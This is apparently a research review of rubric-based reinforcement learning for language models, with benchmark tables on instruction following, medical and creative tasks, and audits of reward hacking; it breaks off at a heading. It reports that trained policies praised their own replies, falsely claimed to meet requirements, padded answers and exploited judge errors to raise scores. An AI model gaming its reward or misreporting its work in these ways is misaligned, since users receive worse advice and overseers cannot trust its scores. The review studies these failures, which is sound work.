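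The testosterone question became one about an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high reading, and the policy's replies differed on 10 of the new question's 13 criteria.

The policy trains with GRPO on 8,000 of these questions. Its reward is

reward = 0.3 × score on general criteria + 0.7 × score on the question's own criteria

where each score is the weighted share of criteria met. The general criteria cover safety, factual accuracy and formatting.

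### QUBRIC's comparison groups

All the copies started from the same version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had already learned to follow instructions by imitation. One group trained with program checks, after the researchers had added constraints that code can verify to the users' requests. Another trained with a Skywork preference reward model, with and without a penalty for long replies. A third trained with rubrics for the original, unrewritten questions. AdvancedIF scores are at criterion level, and the others except IFEval depend on a judge model:

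| Training | IFEval | AdvancedIF | MultiChallenge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 82.2 | 40.2 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Program checks | 89.4 | 81.7 | 45.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Reward model | 78.7 | 84.1 | 45.7 | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Reward model, length penalty | 79.6 | 83.1 | 41.8 | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics, original questions | 80.4 | 81.2 | 44.5 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
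| QUBRIC | 82.3 | 84.2 | 44.5 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Ordinary rubric training improved only the MultiChallenge score here, and the policy did at least as well on that test when trained with program checks or with the reward model without a length penalty. The gain is therefore no evidence that rubrics caused it. This also weakens the case that Surge AI's 10-point gain on the same benchmark came from its experts' criteria.

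The training curves suggest why the original questions worked badly. Scores on the training questions rose while scores on held-out questions fell, and the gap reached about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies became 56% longer and contained more than twice as much hedging. The gap stayed at 0.07 for the rewritten questions, which often ask for an answer of two or three sentences.

QUBRIC scored highest on both Arena-Hard and AdvancedIF, but on AdvancedIF it beat the preference reward model without a length penalty by only 0.1 points. It therefore had no real advantage over that reward model on the benchmark that most directly measures whether a reply meets a user's requirements. Scores with that reward model collapsed on Arena-Hard because replies grew so long that they exceeded the benchmarks' length limits.

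QUBRIC's gains on Arena-Hard depend on which model is the judge. In later tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the gain was 2.6 points instead of 5.5 on hard prompts, and 5.1 instead of 7.3 on creative writing. A second policy, GLM-4.5-Air, also improved, by 4.8 points on hard prompts and 11.4 on creative writing, but the researchers did not train it with any of the other rewards.

Most of QUBRIC's parts seem to be necessary. Polishing the questions' wording without narrowing them gave 67.1 on hard prompts, lower than the starting model. Leaving out the difficulty filter gave 69.7, and using scenarios without key points gave 73.6. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because QUBRIC's policy was trained on different questions from the other policies. This combination of questions and rubrics worked better than rubrics alone, but a reward model might also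 have done better on the rewritten questions.

### Format compliance and answer quality

Rewarding the policy with program checks raised its IFEval score and lowered its Arena-Hard scores. QUBRIC did the opposite, as did Skywork in the RLCF experiment. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell after IFBench's training, much as the Arena-Hard scores fell with program checks.

In its most dramatic form, the trade-off comes from a rubric reward. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and several rubric-based rewards. One was Rubric-ARM, which both of them had helped to develop. Another was their new method, ReVeR. (MulDimIF is a further benchmark of instruction following.)

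| Reward | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1 | 74.5 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 75.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR, first version | 76.0 | 79.7 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, second version | 76.0 | 79.1 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM learned to praise its own replies, as the early RIFL policy had. Of its 541 IFEval replies, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment and 56 claimed to have met the requirements, compared with 10 and 1 for the starting model. These extra lines probably lowered its strict score by breaking rules about length, punctuation or how the reply should end. On the loose score, which can ignore the first or last line, the policy did as well as before training. The extra lines can't explain the whole decline, though,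 because the MulDimIF score also fell by 12 points.

In the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, GRPO with Rubric-ARM raised the strict IFEval score of nominally the same starting model by almost 4 points. The same reward can evidently help or harm a policy depending on training details such as the choice of prompts or the number of steps, so one run with a rubric reward is weak evidence about rubric rewards in general.

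ReVeR's judge labels each criterion as a hard rule, which a reply meets or breaks, or a principle, which a reply can meet to some degree. The reward is the number of hard rules met plus an average score for the principles that is always below 1, so good style can never make up for a broken rule. The judge can also run short Python programs. One prompt required the letter "p" at least 15 times, and the two replies contained it 16 and 13 times. Rubric-ARM had the right criterion but judged by reading, and it chose the reply with 13 every time. ReVeR's judge counted the letters and chose the correct reply in all six runs.

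The policy trained with the second version of ReVeR improved on every test in the table. With the first version, the policy got slightly worse on Arena-Hard, but it improved there too when Liu and Wang used that version for DPO. The trade-off is therefore avoidable. A policy tends to get worse at whatever its reward doesn't measure, which is answer quality when the reward comes from program checks and exact counts when it comes from a judge that only reads the response. RLCF, which like ReVeR combines programs with a judge, also avoided the large losses.

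### From general instructions to law, ethics and medicine

QUBRIC also tests its policies on specialist reasoning, and *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests its policies on medical conversations. Both studies test transfer from general instructions to specialist fields, not the reverse.

QUBRIC's three tests cover moral dilemmas (MoReBench), legal work in Chinese (PLawBench) and reasoning about stories (MuSR). The researchers added a group that had trained on mathematics problems with known answers. Each result comes from a single run:

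| Training | Moral | Legal | Narrative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| Program checks | 52.3 | 52.6 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics, length penalty | 48.7 | 54.0 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
| Rubrics, original questions | 53.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 58.1 |
| QUBRIC | 56.6 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 62.7 |

The differences between the first three averages are too small to interpret, and the 1.7-point gain from ordinary rubrics could also be chance. QUBRIC's 6.3-point gain is harder to attribute to chance because QUBRIC improved on all three tests. The narrative result is the most convincing, since its questions have known answers and no judge scores them. The legal gain shrank from 8.9 points to 4.2 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original judge.

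The legal gains were largest for drafting documents (12.6 points) and advising clients (10.7), and smallest for analysing cases (3.2), which depends more on knowing the statutes. This suggests that the policy learned to reason through a situation more carefully, rather than learning any law. But the rewritten training questions already closely resemble these tests. The trader's failing program and the powerlifter's blood test both present the facts of a professional case and require the reader to draw a conclusion. Training and testing therefore differed much more in subject than in the kind of task, which may be why rubrics for the original questions transferred so weakly.

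Yang and colleagues kept the users' questions and improved the rubrics. Their method tests each proposed criterion on two pairs of replies. For the first pair, a model writes a reply that meets the criterion, then edits the reply to violate it. For the second pair, the model writes the best reply it can that violates the criterion, then edits the reply to meet it. The method keeps the criterion only if a judge prefers the reply that meets it in both pairs.

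The second pair is used to detect criteria that demand something unnecessary. Suppose the task is to identify which of several numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Removing the steps from a good reply leaves an unexplained answer, so the first comparison supports the criterion. But splitting a one-sentence justification into two steps doesn't improve the reply, so the method rejects the criterion.

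The researchers trained three small models with GRPO on about 2,000 WildChat requests, and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations with physicians' criteria. The table compares rubrics that a model wrote in one pass with rubrics from the new method. HealthBench scores replies on five aspects, one of which is instruction following:

| Starting model | Average: before / one pass / new method | Instruction following: before / one pass / new method |
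|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.1 / 25.9 / 27.5 | 36.4 / 36.3 / 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 / 29.8 / 31.8 | 42.0 / 42.4 / 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 / 36.6 / 37.7 | 46.6 / 45.9 / 48.6 |

One-pass rubrics raised the average by less than a point for each model, and the new method raised it by 2 to 3 points. The gains are small but appear in all three models. The study has no comparison group trained with program checks or a preference reward model, so it shows that better rubrics transfer better than worse ones, but not that rubrics were needed.

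In all three models, the new method improved completeness and quality of communication the most. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 13.9 to 19.3 for completeness and from 51.1 to 55.8 for communication, but only from 22.4 to 22.9 for accuracy. A longer reply can meet more of the physicians' criteria without giving better medical advice. Length did affect the same model's results on ordinary chat, where its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 19 points before adjustment for length and by 9 after. Yang and colleagues did not adjust the scores for the health conversations in a similar way.

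## Training in a specialist field and testing general instruction following

Yang and colleagues found that training on rubrics for ordinary requests can slightly improve a model's health conversations. The reverse, training on medical rubrics and testing on ordinary requests, is a harder test of whether models learn a general skill. If such training made a model better at keeping to a word limit, or at following a request the user made ten messages earlier, the model would have learned more than the content of its rubrics.

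*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, which three researchers at Apple published in August 2026, comes closest to directly testing whether training in a specialist field affects general instruction following. The researchers trained three models on health conversations and then measured the models' scores on IFEval.

### What physicians' rubrics reward

The health conversations come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. Its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to a survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Mehta and colleagues report 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Replies gain points for meeting some criteria and lose points for making the mistakes described in others.

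In one conversation, a user has had mild ear pain for a few days and mentions having "standard ear drops from the pharmacy". The rubric rewards replies that explain possible causes, such as infection, earwax and swimmer's ear, and penalises replies that recommend the drops without first asking what they are.

Training on criteria like these could plausibly improve or worsen general instruction following. A model that learns to look for missing information might pay closer attention to what any user has written, but it might also exceed word limits more often if it learns to add causes, warnings and questions to every reply.

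### A teacher that can read the rubric

The Apple researchers call the rubric privileged information because the model can use it during training but not afterwards. Their method, self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model:

1. The first copy, the student, sees only the user's message and writes a reply.
2. The second copy, the teacher, sees the same message and the rubric, arranged as a list of things the reply should do and a list of things it should not. It reads the student's reply and, at each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next.
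3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The method uses no judge model. The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model either, because a model does much better when it can read the criteria. At Scale AI, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues developed a very similar method and measured this advantage (*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, 2026). Qwen2.5-7B scored 33% on a set of medical rubrics when given only the prompts, and 78% when also given the rubrics. Across four models, students that could not see the rubrics gained about a fifth of this advantage through training.

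The method also gives more detailed feedback than GRPO, which applies one number to the whole reply. If the student starts to recommend the ear drops, the teacher can give a low probability to the words of the recommendation without penalizing the rest of the reply.

Giving the teacher a rubric worked better than giving it a model answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.9% on HealthBench before training, between 15.9% and 17.2% after training with model answers, and between 20.3% and 21.5% after training with rubrics. The researchers' explanation is that a rubric applies to any attempt by the student, while a model answer is only one of many good replies and seldom resembles the student's own. On the untrained model, they found that the rubric changed the teacher's predictions for the student's replies 1.7 times as much as the model answer did.

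### Two ways to measure the distance

There are two common measures of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, they are

forward = Σ p ln(p/q)

reverse = Σ q ln(q/p)

where each sum covers every possible next token. Suppose the teacher would begin a sentence with "Which" 20% of the time, to ask about the ear drops, but the student would do so only 0.1% of the time. If we treat all other words as a single option, the forward distance is 0.88 and the reverse distance is 0.22. Now suppose the student begins with some other word 20% of the time and the teacher would use it only 0.1% of the time. The forward distance is then 0.22 and the reverse distance 0.88.

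Forward training therefore pushes the student hardest to adopt habits it lacks, and reverse training to drop habits the teacher would avoid. The Apple researchers argue that reverse training keeps the student closer to its original behaviour, and so should damage skills outside the health rubrics less.

### What happened to IFEval

The researchers trained on 2,000 conversations and tested on 2,500 others. With each of the two measures, they tried training only a small set of added weights and training the whole model. For comparison, they trained each model using GRPO with a weighted rubric reward. GPT-4.1 supplied the verdicts for that reward and also graded the final test.

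The table gives changes in percentage points. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for training added weights and the second is for training the whole model. The last row comes from a separate experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which used rubrics for creative writing and empathy.

| Training field | Model | Method | Tests in the same field | IFEval |
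|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Qwen2.5-7B | Rubric reward | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Health | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-distillation, forward | +4.6 / +4.3 | −4.6 / −3.8 |
| Health | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-distillation, reverse | +3.4 / +3.6 | +2.1 / −0.7 |
| Health | Qwen2.5-14B | Rubric reward | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Health | Qwen2.5-14B | Self-distillation, forward | +5.5 / +7.8 | −4.1 / −3.4 |
| Health | Qwen2.5-14B | Self-distillation, reverse | +5.6 / +7.0 | −3.2 / −1.0 |
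| Health | Llama 3.1 8B | Rubric reward | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Health | Llama 3.1 8B | Self-distillation, forward | +5.6 / +5.5 | +1.4 / 0.0 |
| Health | Llama 3.1 8B | Self-distillation, reverse | +6.3 / +7.2 | −1.2 / −1.0 |
| Creative writing and empathy | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubric reward | Improved | −5.9 |

The rubric reward hardly changed the health models' IFEval scores, but it hardly improved their health scores either. Qwen2.5-14B went from 51.8% to 51.4% on IFEval and from 26.9% to 26.8% on HealthBench. A model that learns almost nothing about health has nothing to transfer to other tasks and is unlikely to forget much. These three results therefore can't show how successful training with a medical rubric reward would affect general instruction following.

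Such training can succeed. When Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI used GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts, with 16 replies to each, the HealthBench score of Qwen2.5-7B rose by 9.4 points, although the longer replies also contained more false claims. The Apple team used fewer prompts and eight replies to each, and applied a strong penalty for moving away from the original model because a run without one had produced garbled, non-English text that earned high rewards from the judge. The penalty may have limited what the policy could learn. A policy like the one from Scale AI would be much better suited to an IFEval test, but Scale AI's main experiments covered only medicine and science.

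The self-distillation results are more informative because these models did learn from the rubrics, with every HealthBench score rising by 3.4 to 7.8 points. Their IFEval scores fell in nine of the twelve runs, rose in two and stayed the same in one, with an average change of −1.6 points. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 51.8% to between 47.7% and 50.8%.

The largest gain, 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, probably did not come from the rubrics. When the researchers repeated that run with model answers in place of rubrics, the IFEval score still rose by 1.9 points and the HealthBench score did not change.

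### The training method mattered more than the rubrics

For both Qwen models, IFEval scores fell 0.9 to 6.7 points further with the forward measure than with the reverse one. HealthBench scores were similar with both measures, though slightly higher with the forward one in most of the Qwen runs. The researchers therefore recommend the reverse measure, which is sensible for the Qwen models. With Llama, though, the forward measure did slightly better on IFEval, and each configuration had only one training run, so the pattern might not hold for other model families.

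Ordinary imitation lowered IFEval scores far more than self-distillation did. The researchers had each model write replies with the rubric in view, then trained it to produce the same replies without the rubric. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 51.8% to 36.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 56.7% to 48.8%. Both methods used the same rubrics, so the larger loss must come from how the model learned from them. One likely reason is that self-distillation corrects replies the model would have written anyway, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce finished texts it might never have written.

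The low starting scores are another reason to doubt these results. Qwen2.5-7B started at 56.7% here, but between 72% and 75% in the experiments by Pyatkin, Viswanathan, Liu and Wang, and their colleagues. The larger Qwen model started even lower than the 7B model. The Apple researchers regard that gap as a real difference between the models, partly because it remains under loose scoring, but the test set-up seems a more likely explanation. They used a standard testing program with its default settings, which normally leave out the markers that show a chat model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. If so, they tested the models in an unfamiliar format, and the changes in the table may not match what a user would see.

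### No harm is not the same as improvement

The Apple researchers used IFEval to check whether health training damages other skills, and the reverse measure served that purpose fairly well. But IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points. A training run that leaves the score unchanged could still have caused a loss or gain of two or three points.

None of the health runs shows an improvement that repeated runs confirm and that similar training without the rubrics fails to match.

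IFEval also could not detect the improvement that health rubrics are most likely to produce. A model that has learned to ask which ear drops the user has might also remember a nut allergy when the user later wants a recipe. AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge test this use of context, but a recipe with nuts and one without would get the same IFEval score. The health training may have improved how the models handle meaning and context while slightly weakening their control of format, but we can't tell from the published scores.

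HealthBench's own scores for instruction following and context awareness also don't show whether general instruction following improved. The Apple team measured both on the 1,000 hardest conversations but left them out of its results because nearly all the models scored at the top or bottom of the scale. Even if the scores had distinguished the models, they would have covered only medical conversations. The team says that IFBench would strengthen its evidence. IFBench would show whether the changes extend to less familiar constraints, but it also uses code to check responses, so it would miss most improvements in meaning.

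### Creative writing against strict constraints

Creative writing conflicts with strict instructions more obviously than medicine does. Huang and colleagues used some rubrics that score writing from 1 to 5, instead of yes or no, for an authentic voice, emotional insight or a plain narrative style. Training on these rubrics alone improved open-ended writing but lowered scores by 5.9 points on IFEval and by 6.0 on Collie, another benchmark of writing under constraints.

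Conversely, training only on instruction-following rubrics made the model better at meeting constraints but lowered its score by 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues call this a seesaw effect. They report that training on both kinds of task together often reduced overall performance, but give no scores for such a run.

Their remedy was to train in two stages. The first taught the model to meet constraints, using program checks and fixed rubrics. The second moved on to creative and social tasks, with rubrics for individual prompts. They also added a filter against reward hacking, which gives a reply no reward if it praises the user's question or itself. The final model compares with the original as follows:

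| Test | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Collie | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| IFScale | 54.7 | 60.8 |

The staged model kept most of its ability to follow instructions and improved on two of the three instruction-following tests. Its gains on Collie and IFScale could have come from the first stage, which trained the model to meet constraints, so they are not evidence of transfer from creative writing. The comparison also doesn't show that the order of the stages matters, because the staged model had instruction-following training and the creative-only model had none. A single mixed run might have protected the IFEval score too, but the joint training results needed to settle this are missing.

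Later training does not always weaken instruction following. Chang and colleagues' Amazon model improved on IFEval when it was trained to use tools. Tool use often requires exact formats, which may be why it conflicts less with constraints than creative writing does.

One example from Huang and colleagues suggests that a creative rubric may not produce the style it describes. The rubric requires short, plain sentences and no clichés. When the trained model was asked when in its life it had felt most alive, it described a trek through the Alps on which its body was "a symphony of ache". Before training, the model had answered that it is an AI and has no such experiences. The new answer is more vivid, but it is untrue and its language isn't plain.

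### When one table describes several models

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in medicine, science, writing and instruction following. The scores in a single row of its table come from different policies, so they don't show that one model improved in all four areas.

RubricHub is a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, covering medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Language models wrote the rubrics in three steps:

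1. A model writes criteria for a prompt with an example reply in view, so that the criteria fit what a reply might actually contain.
2. Another step merges the criteria of several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and removes duplicates and conflicts.
3. A model compares two very good replies and adds harder criteria that capture what makes a reply exceptional.

RubricHub's rubrics work well within a field. Training on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* gave a HealthBench score of 47.7% with the original rubrics and 62.1% with new RubricHub rubrics.

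For their main results, Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate good replies from a mixed dataset. They then ran reinforcement learning separately for each of the five fields. For medicine and instruction following, the results look like this:

| Policy | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation, before the fields separate | 44.4 | 80.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on medicine | 69.3 | – |
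| After reinforcement learning on instruction following | – | 92.6 |

The main results don't show whether training in one field improves performance in the other, because they give no IFEval score for the medical policy and no HealthBench score for the instruction-following policy. The 12.6-point gain on IFEval came from training on instruction-following prompts from IFTrain, so it shows that rubric training improves instruction following, but not that medical training does.

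Filling in these cells would take fairly little work. The five policies share a starting point and a training method, so testing each one on every benchmark would show where training in one field helps or harms performance in another. The medical policy gained 25 points on HealthBench during reinforcement learning, far more than any of the Apple models, so testing it on IFEval, or preferably AdvancedIF, would be a much stronger test of transfer.

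Li and colleagues report IFEval scores for some other teams' specialist models. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model trained with rubrics, scored 83.6%. DR-Tulu-8B, which writes research reports, scored 30.1%, whereas an ordinary Qwen3-4B scored 80.6%. Without the specialists' scores from before their training, these figures don't show what the training changed. DR-Tulu-8B might have lost the ability to follow simple constraints, or it might treat every prompt as a research question.

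### Transfer to using tools and answering science questions

Rubric training in one field can improve other abilities, but researchers have not yet shown that it improves instruction following. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, in a simulated company that sells computer parts. The model used 23 tools to handle customer-support tasks, for example by searching orders or checking whether a product qualified for a refund. The simulation includes ordinary traps, such as a search tool that returns at most ten results without warning that more exist. The model received a fractional reward for its final response and trained for one pass over 1,000 tasks.

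In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model wrote each question and its rubric from a passage. The judge could read the passage when marking answers, but Llama could not, so it had to rely on what it had already learned.

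| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Held-out support tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| Customer support | BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Customer support | τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Customer support | Toolathlon (long tasks in many applications) | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Science documents | GPQA Main | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| Science documents | GPQA Diamond | 24.2 | 32.3 |
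| Science documents | MATH | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| Science documents | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |

The support-trained model improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on the three outside tests. τ²-Bench Retail is similar to the training tasks, since both involve serving a shop's customers. Toolathlon's tasks, such as grading coursework and managing servers, are less similar, so its results are better evidence of transfer. However, it has only 108 tasks, so the gain of 6.8 points amounts to about seven more successes. The share of tasks that the model solved in all three attempts also rose, from 9.3% to 17.6%, so the gain seems to reflect greater reliability and not only luck.

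No comparison group trained on the same tasks with a different reward, so most of these gains might have come from practice with tools rather than from the rubric-based reward.

The science results are less convincing than their size suggests. GPQA questions have four options, so the starting scores of about 25% are what a model would get by guessing. An 8-point rise from there could mean that the policy reasons better about science, or that it became better at completing an answer in the required form. The two GPQA results are also not independent, because the Diamond questions are a subset of the Main set. The gains in mathematics are smaller, at 2.8 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K. Bhattarai and colleagues treat the results as evidence from a single training run, not as a stable estimate.

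Neither experiment tested general instruction following. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the research skills and expert knowledge of a model trained on research tasks, but not how well it followed instructions.

Customer support may be the more promising field for such a test. Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training and found that it applied company policies and date limits more accurately. These constraints stay in force throughout a task, much like the system prompts in AdvancedIF, and the same model could be tested on that benchmark without further training.

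## Audits of trained models: higher rubric scores and worse answers

In the RubricHub experiments, reinforcement learning on medical rubrics raised a policy's score by 25 points on HealthBench, whose rubrics are much like those used in training. A gain like this could mean that the policy gives better medical answers, or only that it has learned to write replies that score well on such rubrics. Several studies from 2026 try to distinguish these possibilities by grading replies with a standard not used in training, such as a stronger judge, a judge with no rubric, or a different set of physicians' criteria.

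### Errors by the judge

At Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. To find the judges' errors, the researchers had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same replies. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

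| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly earned reward was for criteria that the replies had probably not met. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% with the weak judge and then fell to 27.7%, whereas it ended at 31.6% with the strong judge.

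In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted a reply that met only some of a criterion's requirements. Such a judge would pass the hikes reply on criterion 2 because its headers are bold, even though the criterion also requires italics and underlining.

### Rubrics that reward adding things

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric itself is incomplete. The researchers therefore had the panel compare the original model with the policy trained under gpt-oss-120b, on 500 medical prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

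| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because rubrics omit important failures. Listing the facts and warnings that a good reply should contain is much easier than listing every way a reply could be misleading, padded or subtly false. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight is on criteria that reward including something, and only 8.6% is on criteria that reward being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of the first kind that replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult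 a doctor, which a model can add to almost any reply without knowing more medicine.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with more criteria of the second kind, and they ran each setting only once.

The judges without a rubric also had detailed instructions that made a long reply likely to lose. They had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply. Length probably lowered the accuracy rating too, because that rating depends on the number of false claims and the trained policy's replies were almost three times as long. As replies met more criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The extra false claims could still harm a patient who acts on one, but they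 don't mean that training reduced the policy's medical knowledge.

### Coverage and appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, found a similar reversal and explains it differently. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, using the ordinary weighted sum of verdicts as the reward, and repeated the training three times. They then measured two things:

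- Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, which uses the criteria written for each conversation.
- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Neither set of criteria was in the training data, but the coverage criteria are more like the training rubrics.

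In one test conversation, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires a referral brief enough not to distract the parent from seeking care. The other requires the reply to find out, or allow for, the details that determine whether this is an emergency.

### How easy criteria pay for a missed vital one

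The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which allows compensation like that in the sodium bicarbonate example. In one training prompt, someone has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which only repeats the user's message, has a weight of 8. A reply that omits the warning signs can therefore make up 8 of the 10 lost points by mentioning the accident.

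The reward for meeting a criterion depends on its weight, regardless of how hard it is to meet, so the easiest criteria give the quickest gains. The researchers tested this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

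To limit compensation, they put the criteria into groups that count only if a reply satisfies every criterion in the group:

reward = Σₖ Wₖ Πᵢ qᵢ / Σₖ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of group k, the product covers the criteria in that group, and qᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group has four criteria and the policy meets each of the first three independently 80% of the time. Meeting the fourth then earns the group's weight about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If the policy meets each of the first three only 20% of the time, meeting the fourth earns the weight less than 1% of the time.

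The paper's own method, ProRubric, also has a model rewrite each group as a short description that ends by stating what makes a reply fail. For the car accident, one group covers emergency care and is worth 59 of the 233 points. A reply fails the whole group if, for example, it presents the situation as non-urgent.

The table compares this method with other changes to the reward. All scores are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

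| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight for critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
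| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum without reducing coverage, but its policy still scored 17 points below the untrained model. Asking the judge for one overall score, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.), worked as well in medicine and needs no rewriting.

### Weighing the two explanations

The best evidence for compensation is the gain from grouping the criteria, because their wording stayed the same. Grouping recovered about a third of the points lost (8.9 of 28.1). The overall score recovered slightly more, but it is a less clean test of compensation because a judge scoring the whole reply can also penalize padding that no criterion mentions.

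Compensation can't be the whole explanation, though. Another variant merged each rubric into a single pass-or-fail description, so that no criterion could make up for another, and appropriateness still reached only 36.9. The paper attributes ProRubric's remaining loss to compensation between its groups, but this variant has the same loss with only one group.

Missing criteria probably account for much of the rest. When the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, the weighted-sum policy rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping achieved. ProRubric with the same addition reached 43.1. The paper does not count the extra criterion as part of its method because it overlaps heavily with what the physicians' criteria check. But the improvement is what the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues predicts,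 since naming a failure in the rubric made it less common. In RIFL, He and colleagues dealt with self-praise in the same way. The two explanations are compatible, and developers have good reason to act on both.

The researchers reject length as a third explanation too quickly. Halving the length limit barely helped, but the replies were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and most of the harm from padding may occur at shorter lengths. When they trained ProRubric with a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model, replies averaged 4,900 characters. Appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage 30.5, arguably the best balance of any reinforcement-learning run in the paper.

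Training by imitation avoided the loss. Qwen3-4B learned from RubricHub's example replies, each the best of six by rubric score, and reached 66.3 on appropriateness. Its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's, but its score on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Rubrics may therefore be safer for choosing good examples than as a target for reinforcement learning, at least where a long reply can hide the main advice.

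### The yardsticks are judge models too

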